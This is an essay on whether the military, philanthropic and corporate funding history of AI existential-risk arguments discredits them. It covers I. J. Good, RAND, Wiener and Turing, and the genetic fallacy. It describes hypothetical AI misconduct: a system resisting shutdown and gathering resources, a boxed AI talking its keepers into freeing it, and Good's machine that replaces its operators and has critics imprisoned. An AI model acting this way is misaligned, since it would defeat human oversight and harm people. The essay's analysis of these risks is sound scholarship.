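# Can the Funding History of AI-Risk Arguments Discredit Them?

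## What does it mean to judge AI-risk arguments by who funded them?

The AI-risk argument is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Computer scientists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have put forward versions of it. Some critics trace the fear to Cold War think tanks and defence agencies, to a small circle of rich donors, or to the AI companies themselves, and suggest that anyone who knows this history should trust the argument less.

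*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that people could lose control of AI in five steps. It is hard to specify what people want a machine to do, as King Midas learned when his food turned to gold. Intermediate goals such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its final goal unchanged will help a system whatever that final goal is (philosophers call this instrumental convergence). A system that can improve its own design might then quickly surpass human ability, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. When people notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to shut it down or alter it, it has a reason to resist. If by then it plans and persuades far better than they do, they will probably fail. The paper separates this scenario from misuse, such as a small group using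 AI to design a pathogen, where the danger does not depend on the system escaping human control.

Critics can dispute any of these steps, but none of them is about who paid for the work. A critic who starts from the funding therefore has to explain how it is relevant to those steps.

A funding-source genealogy is a history of an idea that explains the idea's rise by who paid for the work behind it. A complete one identifies a funder and the work it paid for, then traces that work's influence to the people who hold the idea today. The funding usually has to amount to patronage, meaning lasting financial support that gives the funder influence over what researchers study, so a single travel grant would not be enough.

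### The Cold War version

Three American institutions come up repeatedly in the Cold War history. RAND is a non-profit research organisation set up to support the US Air Force, and its strategists worked out how a nuclear war might go. The Institute for Defense Analyses is a non-profit that has carried out studies for the Department of Defense since the 1950s. ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA), is the department's agency for funding new technology, and in the 1960s it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

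James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* connects this world to the AI-risk argument more directly than most. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, begins in the 1950s with RAND, which he calls the "conceptual nursery" for the idea of intelligence as pure calculation, separate from culture and politics. He then turns to the mathematician John von Neumann, who, a colleague recalled in 1958, had spoken of a technological "singularity". Next come Good and the rationalists and futurists around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed much of the modern argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, then paid for research on AI safety, and organisations aligned with the movement became established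 in universities and policy circles.

In O'Sullivan's account, RAND passed down a style of reasoning. He names no military grant or contract for work on machines escaping control, so his term for the account, an "intellectual genealogy", is accurate. He traces funding sources only when he reaches the philanthropists.

He nevertheless concludes that predicting superintelligence is more "a strategy for power" than a warning, and that the prediction spreads because a well-resourced movement gave it money and access, not because experts broadly agree on its urgency. He narrows this conclusion by granting that Bostrom built a rigorous framework and that the abstract work clarified questions of control that later informed policy. He also says that his own proposals for democratic control of AI do not depend on whether superintelligence ever arrives. He therefore has a reason to distrust the people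 and institutions promoting the AI-risk argument, but not a reason to think the argument false.

Military funding for AI is much easier to document. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh notes that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were both at RAND when they began work on their theorem-proving program, that the Navy funded the lab where Frank Rosenblatt developed an early neural network, and that the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported Marvin Minsky at MIT. Haigh doubts that the money influenced the ideas much. He is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War spending to their own obsessions, though he expects historians to go on arguing about it. He also points out that military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development funding in the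 1950s, so military support was common in American computing at the time. These grants paid people to build intelligent machines, and documenting them does not explain the origins of the fear that such machines would escape human control.

### Matias and the arms-control scientists

In August 2026, J. Nathan Matias, founder of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, brought the Cold War into the debate in another way. His essay *Strange Stability* takes its title from historian Benjamin Wilson's new book about Cold War arms-control scientists. Matias compares the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons in 1968 with those who warn about AI now. He does not claim that the Pentagon paid for the AI-risk argument.

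In Wilson's account, as Matias retells it, experts at universities and think tanks gained money and power by publicly advising the government and campaigning for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. Matias made a "bingo card" of things in it that he recognised from the AI debates of 2026. The card includes technologists who argue that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society, and scientists who hide their investments and consulting work while seeking influential government roles. It also includes the whistleblower, a type of hero that in his view the media created, and that sometimes lets insiders keep profiting from an industry they mildly criticise.

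Wilson's best story is about the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who wrote a well-known article against missile defence for *Scientific American* in 1968. According to Wilson, they had submitted a draft in favour of the weapon, and the magazine persuaded them to oppose it. A later generation saw the pair as models of the independent scientist working in the public interest, without knowing that both men held contracts with weapons makers at the time.

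Matias draws two main lessons. First, he writes that experts in the nuclear debate could make "stability" mean whatever they needed it to mean, and he suspects that "safety" and "alignment" now serve the AI industry in the same way. Second, he thinks people should ask of any insider who offers hard truths how they got there and who benefits from what they say. He also cites Commander Michael Axel, who reviewed Wilson's book for the US Naval Institute and noted that nuclear experts became unusually influential because states so rarely use nuclear weapons that policymakers had to rely on experts' forecasts. Matias sees the same dependence wherever experts get the public to focus on speculative harms instead of visible ones.

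Here he comes close to making the full charge. When well-funded luminaries tell apocalyptic stories about future AI, he says, he wonders whether they are trying to re-create something like the military-industrial complex and its job security. He presents this as a suspicion, and his evidence would not support more, since he names no AI scientist with a concealed contract. The resemblance between 1968 and 2026 is a reason to look for hidden interests, but it doesn't show that they exist.

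Matias then applies the same reasoning to himself. Any argument among experts about the science of AI, he writes, is also a fight over who gets money and influence. When he and other scientists outside the industry call for independent evaluation of AI that is already in wide use, they too are "making a financial argument". He wants governments, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms to offer stable middle-class jobs to people who test AI systems, as they already do for medicine, cars and food. He defends this as a measure against corruption. If a financial stake were enough to discredit a position, it would discredit his too. He therefore needs a way to distinguish between stakes, and the essay offers two possible tests: whether the expert conceals the stake, and whether the expert depends on the industry under examination.

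### Donors and companies

Other critics point to present-day philanthropy instead of the Cold War. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a handful of donors connected with effective altruism have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The largest by far is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the network of groups they fund is a top-down movement, not a grassroots one. A third version of the charge concerns company money. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about extinction to distract lawmakers from the harm their products do now.

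These authors draw different inferences from their histories. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, went furthest. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research and argued that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money". His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But China and the United States differ in many ways besides the activity of effective altruists, so the poll doesn't establish that donors caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. He also said that if some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". Sacks has interests of his own, since by April 2026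 he had left the post and launched a political fund devoted to AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Weiss-Blatt herself questions the movement's credibility. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she collects old forum posts in which prominent members advised one another to recruit people by talking about malaria nets and to keep quiet about AI in public. She concludes that the movement does not deserve the trust its anti-poverty work earned it. If she reads the posts correctly, they are good evidence that these members were not candid, but they contain nothing about whether a capable machine would resist being shut down.

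The literary scholar Harper (2021) is the most restrained of the group. In *Elites Against Extinction*, he traces worry about human extinction to British eugenicists of the 1920s and 1930s and observes that billionaires are "quietly bankrolling" today's extinction research. He does not conclude that the research is worthless or treat the researchers as villains. He calls their aims laudable and asks only that they face up to a history that "bears scrutiny". Matias, who hedges with "I wonder", is closer to Harper than to Sacks.

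### Five things a funding history might discredit

People disagree partly because the "it" in "distrust it" can refer to different things. A funding history might discredit the claim that AI could escape control, the argument for that claim, the witness who vouches for it, the choice of what to research, or a policy based on the claim. Evidence that discredits one may not affect the others.

James Lewis goes after the claim. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for a Washington think tank, he calls the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence nonsense, and only then asks why people believe it. Part of his answer is that nuclear war left behind a template for stories about technology ending the world. The order is important. Lewis rests the charge of falsehood on a run of failed predictions, among them the mass famine that writers forecast in the 1960s, and he uses the nuclear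 ancestry to explain a mistake that he thinks he has already established. (Failed forecasts of famine are thin evidence about AI, but they are at least an attempt at evidence.)

To discredit the argument, a critic has to find a step that fails. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), attempts this. It objects that the comparison between AI and nuclear war, which it dates to the early Cold War, ignores what people later learned about nuclear threats. That objection would be just as good if nobody had ever received a military grant. O'Sullivan's point about RAND could work in the same way. If strategists there did pass on a mistaken picture of intelligence as calculation, the step about machines rapidly surpassing people might rest on that mistake. The history would then help a critic find the step to examine, but the critic would still have to show that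 the picture is wrong.

Most people cannot check every step of an argument, so they rely on other people's judgment, and funding is obviously relevant to how far they should trust it. Someone who opposed missile defence because Bethe and Garwin seemed disinterested had reason to think again on learning of the contracts, even though the physics in the article had not changed. (The contracts do not explain the article very well, however, since it attacked a weapon.) Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the five-step outline above, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and has received millions from Elon Musk. Readers may want to discount his verdict on the critics, but they can examine the five steps for themselves. RAND now publishes on advanced AI with philanthropic support. Its *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes a statement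 that donors have no influence over its findings, with directions to a full list of donors. Outsiders can use the list, but believing the assurance still requires trusting RAND.

Funding can also affect what gets researched, even when every published result is correct. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has spent $336 million on AI safety research and mentions OpenAI's grants for work on controlling superhuman systems. O'Sullivan worries that this kind of funding draws young researchers away from the harm AI does now. Military funding also continues in this area. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration among the funders of research on AI and nuclear war, alongside RAND, Open Philanthropy and the AI company Anthropic. Critics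 of this spending are objecting that other questions went unasked, and the AI-risk argument could still be sound even if they are right.

The last target is policy. In March 2024, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* linked Open Philanthropy's $25 million gift to RAND with RAND's part in shaping President Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI. It also attacked a report for the State Department that proposed possible jail terms for unauthorised AI development. The gift gave a donor's allies an opportunity for influence, and it is fair to ask whether officials also heard from people with other views. But someone could accept all five steps of the AI-risk argument and still oppose jail terms, or reject the argument and want strict rules on AI for other reasons.

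## Did military money produce the fear that machines could escape control?

Almost everyone who built or studied computers between 1940 and 1965 took government money at some point, so we would expect the same of the people who first worried about losing control of machines. Tracing that worry to its funding therefore requires more evidence than this. Anyone can check text by text what the author claimed about loss of control, who was paying at the time, and whether the connection is documented or a guess.

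### I. J. Good and his employers

Good is the best candidate, but *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives loss of control very little space. In it he called the runaway self-improvement of machines an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine, one far cleverer than any person, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. A little later he acknowledged that the human race might become redundant.

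Good thanked a Mrs Euthie Anthony of the Institute for Defense Analyses for typing the paper, but critics can cite more than a typist. According to his curriculum vitae at Virginia Tech (2004), he was a consultant to the institute's Communications Research Division, a codebreaking group, from 1962 to 1964. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, so a defence institute was paying him while he wrote. (By the time the paper came out he had moved to Oxford and a laboratory of the Science Research Council, a civilian body.)

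The consultancy was typical of his career. Zabell (2023) calculates in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that Good spent 20 of the 26 years after his doctorate outside universities, mostly in defence-related posts. Good broke German naval ciphers under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and worked at its successor, GCHQ, from 1948 to 1959. He said much later that he had returned to secret work partly because the Cold War was intensifying.

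The documented link stops there. Nobody has produced a contract or a request from the institute for a paper on superhuman machines, and Good first presented the material at a 1962 conference on "biocommunications" in Los Angeles, then to electrical engineers in January 1963. He had also held the idea for years. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he predicted an "explosive" development of science once machines could design machines, and his notes refer to a remark in a statistics journal in 1951 and an IBM research report of June 1959.

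Those dates rule out the Institute for Defense Analyses as the source of the idea. They don't rule out GCHQ, which employed Good in 1951 and into 1959, so a critic would do better to look there. But there is almost no evidence about his work at GCHQ. Good changed the subject when an interviewer asked about those years, and the only hint Zabell found was of a project to decipher Soviet messages. The University of St Andrews biography reports that in the early 1950s Good described his GCHQ work as pointless but harmless.

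IBM hired Good for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, the neural network that Rosenblatt had developed with Navy money. In his 1959 report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and other Automata*, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. This warning is much starker than the clause about docility, and it apparently came out of a short job for a computer company. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the report in a timeline of early arguments. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute at the time, a non-profit that worked on the problem, so he had some reason to want the concern to have a long history.

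If defence money influenced Good's 1965 paper at all, it is hard to see how it pushed the paper towards fear. The paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". People who quote Good on the intelligence explosion nearly always leave this sentence out, according to an essay at Gizmodo. Good then argues for spending money on the machine. He takes an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and values the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admits that "the sign is uncertain". He doubts that anyone could raise more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it. If the machine's value is positive, those figures justify the project even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

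Good's 1962 essay is even more optimistic. He guessed that all this would happen around 1978. He wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations, and supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to merge.

Good changed his mind in old age. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good wrote a short autobiographical note in 1998 suggesting that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should perhaps be "extinction". A defence institute was paying him when he wrote the hopeful original, but by 1998 he had retired from Virginia Tech and was on a professor's pension.

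### Von Neumann, RAND's forecasters and Vinge

Von Neumann's military ties were closer than Good's. He played a critical part in the Manhattan Project and later pushed for missiles that could carry hydrogen bombs, as Kreitner (2025) recalls in *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI*. RAND paid him $200 a month, then an average salary, for the thoughts he had while shaving, according to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*.

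In lectures from 1948 and 1949 that Muehlhauser quotes, von Neumann argued that there is a threshold of complexity for machines that build other machines. Machines below it can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become "explosive". This comes close to Good's idea, but von Neumann was trying to explain how things reproduce, and these passages contain no warning about control. RAND was paying him for a general theory of war, not for a theory of automata, so any connection between the contract and the lectures is a guess.

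Von Neumann's remark about a "singularity", which O'Sullivan puts near the start of his genealogy, is weaker evidence. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the word, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seemed to mean normal progress rather than the creation of superhuman intellect.

RAND's forecasters make a better test because they could choose what to worry about. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes a trial of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Eighty-two people, 42 of them RAND staff or consultants, served on six panels covering scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

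The automation panel's second questionnaire did include the possibility of computing machines becoming "the most significant intelligence on earth". The panel disagreed so widely about the date that the middle half of the answers extended to "never". Gordon and Helmer suspected that the wording was ambiguous, so they dropped the item about machines overtaking people and instead asked when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The panel eventually reached a median date of 1990, with half the answers between 1984 and 2000.

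Gordon and Helmer then listed four dangers they thought the forecasts implied: another major war, an unfair distribution of food and resources, the social effects of automation, and the misuse of genetics and life extension. They worried that automation would cause unemployment, which might leave most people "economically useless". They expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000 and attached no warning to them. The weapons panel thought battlefield computers and robot sentries were feasible and effective.

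Two other RAND papers from 1964 have the same emphasis. *On the explosion of automation* is about retraining people whose jobs disappear, and Bellman, in *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion*, urged the country to face the economic and political effects before they arrived. If military funding produced a fear of runaway machines, we would expect to find it at RAND in 1964. But RAND's people wrote about jobs in these papers, which were the ones that dealt with the dangers of thinking machines, though they are a small part of what RAND produced.

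Vinge argued in a 1993 paper that locking up a superhuman machine would fail, because a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, but NASA is a civilian agency, and sponsoring a symposium is much less than supporting his research. Vinge taught at San Diego State University, and he had already published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in 1983.

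### Butler, Turing and Wiener

The fear is much older than the Pentagon. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that machines would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He proposed destroying every machine. Butler was at least half joking and did not explain how a machine would come to think, but his letter, which no patron funded, already claimed that people would lose control of machines.

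The idea persisted in fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots exterminate humanity, and LessWrong's *History of AI risk thought* adds two stories by John W. Campbell from 1932 and 1935. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI's existential dangers, goes back further, to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

In 1951 Turing became the first person who knew how computers worked to state the fear seriously. In a lecture in Manchester he argued that machines which learned from experience would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In the same sentence he named his source, Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk that year he said that even if people could keep machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power "at strategic moments", they ought to feel greatly humbled.

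The University of Manchester was paying Turing's salary. He had spent the war breaking codes and still did some consulting for GCHQ, so a determined critic could argue that he had military funding too. The record does support one connection, which is that Bletchley Park brought Turing and Good together, and they talked about thinking machines there between shifts. Without the war, Good might have remained a pure mathematician. The British state was therefore responsible for an important friendship, but that hardly makes it responsible for what the two men concluded.

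Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), is the most instructive case. During the Second World War the American government paid him and the engineer Julian Bigelow to work on predicting the paths of enemy aircraft so that guns could hit them. In 1943 the two of them and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a paper arguing that a machine with feedback can have a purpose. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, later said that the old dispute over whether mechanisms can have purposes ended with this work. The AI-risk argument needs machines that pursue goals, so the wartime funding does seem connected to an idea the argument depends on.

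Yet Wiener turned against the military before he issued his warning. In January 1947 *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter refusing to send a missile engineer a copy of one of his wartime reports, and he took no more military work. His warning about machines that learn appeared in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that such a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they should be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He warned, for example, that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival.

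A critic could correctly reply that MIT depended on defence contracts in 1960. But Wiener had publicly given up military funding by then, and his example of what could go wrong was a nuclear war machine. If he still counts as a product of military patronage, so does almost any American scientist of the period. The military did give him the technical problem from which he learned to think about machines with purposes, and he knew at first hand what armed forces might do with such a machine.

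### What the best-funded researchers said

If defence money encouraged alarm, the people who received the most should have been the most alarmed. Newell, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy led the three laboratories that dominated American AI. ARPA funded all three substantially, although Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked, caught up with MIT and Stanford only in the 1970s.

In 1960 Simon exuberantly predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. He expected the shift to leave proportionally fewer scientists and executives and more people pushing wheelbarrows. This was a prediction about work, and he said nothing there about machines refusing orders.

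In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982), which DARPA sponsored, Newell tried to list every dispute he believed had been prominent in AI. The list has 36 entries, counting disputes that resurfaced, and ranges from symbols versus numbers to toy versus real problems. None of them concerns danger or control. The nearest is "Replacing versus Helping Humans". Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, so the list shows what a leading insider thought important and may miss arguments on the fringes.

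Minsky, who had a great deal of military funding, is a partial exception. In *Scientific American* in 1966, he wrote that programs with a genuine capacity to improve themselves would set off a rapid evolutionary process. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that people could always compete with them, and left open whether people could keep control of the machines or would even want to. But he raised the subject calmly, in an article promoting the field, and went on building the machines. McCarthy wrote little about danger. In the 1990s he advised against giving robots humanlike emotions, mainly because he was concerned about how people would come to treat them.

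According to Haigh, early AI had few products to sell and needed expensive computers, so it depended on persuading a handful of rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. Researchers therefore had little reason to warn those sponsors that success might be a catastrophe. ARPA also had few means of imposing a doctrine. It supported well-connected groups without formal competition and without asking for specific results. The computer scientist Philip Agre, who trained at MIT in those years, wrote that if AI was the military's servant, it had "a wildly indulgent master". Minsky maintained that defence money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

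The intelligence agencies could be sceptical even about computers' abilities. An early CIA article, *Capabilities Prospects and Implications*, reassured its readers that the computer "does not 'think'" and only goes through predetermined operations. Military funding did not produce agreement either, since RAND published Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI and Joseph Weizenbaum wrote his at ARPA-supported MIT.

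In the 1980s, much of the alarm about military AI came from people who wanted to cut the Pentagon's budget. Kreitner quotes a 1983 article in *The Nation* by Stan Norris of the Center for Defense Information, who feared that robots and automated analysis would make war by miscalculation more likely. In 1985, a graduate student named Paul Edwards warned in the same magazine against giving machines partial control over launching nuclear weapons. Edwards feared that the computers would be unreliable, so he should not count as an early believer in the danger of machines too capable to control.

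The funding story is partly right. The AI-risk argument assumes that machines will eventually match and exceed people, the belief that sponsors rewarded. A critic could fairly say that military money helped make human-level AI sound imminent, and that people who fear it now inherited some of that confidence. Simon's forecast was badly wrong, which is a good reason to have distrusted such forecasts in 1960. But this criticism is about hype, and it applies equally to everyone who hoped to profit from the machines.

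### Did the methods come from the Cold War?

O'Sullivan's version of the charge, that RAND passed on a style of reasoning, is better supported than any claim that the fear was commissioned. Several historians have described that style in detail.

S. M. Amadae argues in *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) that rational choice theory, which explains behaviour as the consistent pursuit of preferences, developed largely at RAND and gave Western democracies an intellectual defence against communism. One of her cases is the economist Kenneth Arrow. While Arrow was at RAND in the late 1940s, Olaf Helmer, who later co-wrote the Delphi study, asked him what it could mean for a country to have preferences when strategists treated it as a player in a game. Arrow's answer became his theorem about the limits of voting systems.

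*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson and five other historians, describes a "Cold War rationality" whose practitioners tried to replace judgement with rules definite enough for a computer to apply. It also shows that they argued constantly about whether the rules worked. Edwards, by then a historian, argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that under ARPA's influence AI became part of an attempt to enclose the United States in a protective bubble of high technology. Haigh accepts that AI benefited from the wider faith in abstraction and modelling.

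Three tools from this world appear in arguments about AI risk, and their histories differ. The first is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Von Neumann proved its first major theorem in 1928 and published the founding book with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, before RAND existed. RAND paid for much of its later development, but Prasad and Schneider are too generous in crediting RAND's scholars with developing the basics.

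Expected utility is older still. To apply it, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version in 1738, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out its link to personal probability in the 1920s. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used expected utility to argue that advanced systems will protect themselves and gather resources. He assumed that a system which improves itself will come to behave like a maximiser of expected utility.

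War did help to keep this way of thinking alive. Zabell shows that Good learned his practical approach to probability from Turing, who used it to weigh evidence about the settings of the German naval cipher machine when academic statisticians had nearly abandoned it. After the war Good published many of the wartime results in sanitised form, without saying where they came from. Military support for the method is therefore documented, as is its transmission to an author of the AI-risk argument. In 1965 Good used the method, in his sums about Keynes, to argue for building the machine.

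Expert forecasting has the clearest origin of the three, since RAND researchers invented the Delphi method. Gordon and Helmer asked some of their panels for the years by which they considered an event 50 percent and 90 percent likely. Modern surveys of AI researchers ask nearly the same question. Gordon and Helmer also published objections that apply to the later surveys, including that few respondents are expert in everything on the questionnaire and that reporting medians hides outliers who may turn out to be right.

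A critic who knows where the picture of the perfectly consistent agent came from may be quicker to ask whether real AI systems behave like maximisers of expected utility. If they do not, Omohundro's derivation loses its support. But the argument that machines might escape control depends less on this method than the history implies. Butler, Turing and Wiener all reached that conclusion without a utility function or a payoff table. The Cold War tools made parts of their argument more exact, and perhaps gave it more authority than it deserved.

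### The argument without the money

We can ask who was paying when each of the five steps that Swoboda and colleagues set out first took a recognisable form. The table gives early statements of each step, mostly from Muehlhauser's timeline, though earlier ones may well exist.

| Step | Early statement | Who was paying |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot say exactly what they want a machine to do | Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947); Wiener (1960) | A science-fiction magazine; MIT |
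| Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal | Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | A publisher |
| Machines design better machines | Good (1951, 1959) | GCHQ; IBM |
| A machine has ways to stop people switching it off | Good (1970) | Virginia Tech |
| People lose the contest | Butler (1863); Turing (1951) | No patron; the University of Manchester |

Only the step about machines designing better machines depends heavily on people in defence jobs, and someone would probably have thought of it anyway. Good remarked that hardly anyone made the point outside science fiction, which implies that science fiction writers had already made it. He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job.

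By 1970, when he was employed by a university and wrote the passage on switching off, he had moved far from the idea of a docile machine. He suggested that a machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and later imprisoned. He thought people would therefore have to watch its motives, as they should with politicians.

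Without military money, the timing would certainly have been different. There would have been fewer and slower computers, and Butler's idea might have stayed in novels for another generation. Wiener might never have worked on machines with purposes, and the habit of asking panels of experts to predict dates might have started somewhere else or not at all. Military money had a large effect on when people took the argument seriously and how they presented it, and it affected the case for building AI in the same ways.

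The idea of a race is the part of this fear that most plainly belongs to the Cold War. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, the superpowers build rival computers, and a machine ends up in control of the planet. The same year, the writer Cade argued that any nation that let a superior machine make its decisions would dominate the others, so every major power would have to either surrender control to a machine or be ruled by a country that already had. It is hard to imagine anyone writing that in 1926. But Jones and Cade did not need military funding to think of it, because by 1966 anyone who read a newspaper knew what an arms race was.

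## Why is rejecting a claim for its origin called a fallacy?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. Suppose a contract turned up proving that a defence institute had commissioned Good's 1965 paper. The paper's argument would still have the same steps, and a critic who dismissed it because of the contract would face the standard objection that this is the genetic fallacy.

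Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel usually get the credit for the name "genetic fallacy", which they used in a 1934 logic textbook, though Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates it more loosely to the 1920s or 1930s. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, points out that Cohen and Nagel had two mistakes in mind. One was to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as early modern philosophers did when they worked out, without historical evidence, how "primitive" man must have invented language or government. The other was to suppose that the history of a science or an institution can replace an analysis of its structure. Later textbook writers widened the term to cover almost any verdict on a belief that rests on the belief's causes. According to Klement, they still disagree about whether it includes favourable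 verdicts.

The reasoning behind the modern version comes more from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he separated how someone came to think of an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, recounts Reichenbach's example of a physicist, who may arrive at a theorem in any way at all but presents it to the public in a tidied form that shows how the facts support it. Reichenbach wanted philosophers to judge the tidied form, and left the study of how the idea arose to psychologists and historians.

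Reichenbach apparently had a personal reason to insist on this distinction. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, and he wrote the book in Istanbul, where he had fled in 1933 after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan jokes that if Reichenbach was right, this story has no philosophical interest. But it does explain why he wanted the distinction, which let him say that a physicist's ancestry has no bearing on the physics.

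The Nazis also feature in an example from Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, in the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*. Nazi Germany was, he writes, the first country to pass a public smoking ban. German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler, who hated smoking, gave his own money to an institute for research on the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry was quick to bring this up. It is a funding-source genealogy, and the funder could hardly be worse. But it gives nobody a reason to smoke, because there is overwhelming independent evidence of the harm, and researchers would have found it if the Nazi party had never existed. (The industry had its own motives for telling the story, and those don't make the story false either.)

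The genetic fallacy is closely related to the ad hominem argument, which answers a claim by criticising whoever makes it, for instance by attacking their motives. Some textbooks treat the genetic fallacy as a variety of ad hominem. But a critic can trace the fear of AI to RAND without criticising any living researcher, or call an AI executive a hypocrite without having a theory about where the idea came from.

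Klement gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose. Her motive is poor, but the position may still be right. If she had instead taken a stand that cost her donations, people might applaud her courage, but that wouldn't make her right either. Similarly, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he did so to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His departure is good evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is correct.

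C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining why he holds his belief without first showing that it is false. The CSIS essay on rumours of doom avoids this because it argues against the claim before explaining why people believe it.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good needed only three sentences for the intelligence explosion. Written out as premises and a conclusion, with one gap filled in, the argument runs:

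1. People will one day build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. A machine that far surpasses people at design could design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn, someone would let them, and the gains would not soon run out.

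Conclusion: there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

To assess whether people will ever build such a machine, a reader can look at what machines do now and how fast they are improving. None of that evidence depends on Good. A proof that some kind of thinking cannot be mechanised would count against the premise, and so would decades without progress towards such a machine. Failed forecasts count for much less. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* argues that some wrong predictions in the past are not a good reason to conclude that nobody will ever create artificial intelligence.

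Readers can judge Good's claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity without trusting him. The claim would be hard to defend if design turned out to depend mostly on things other than thought, such as slow experiments or access to factories, because a machine that out-thought every engineer would still have to wait for those.

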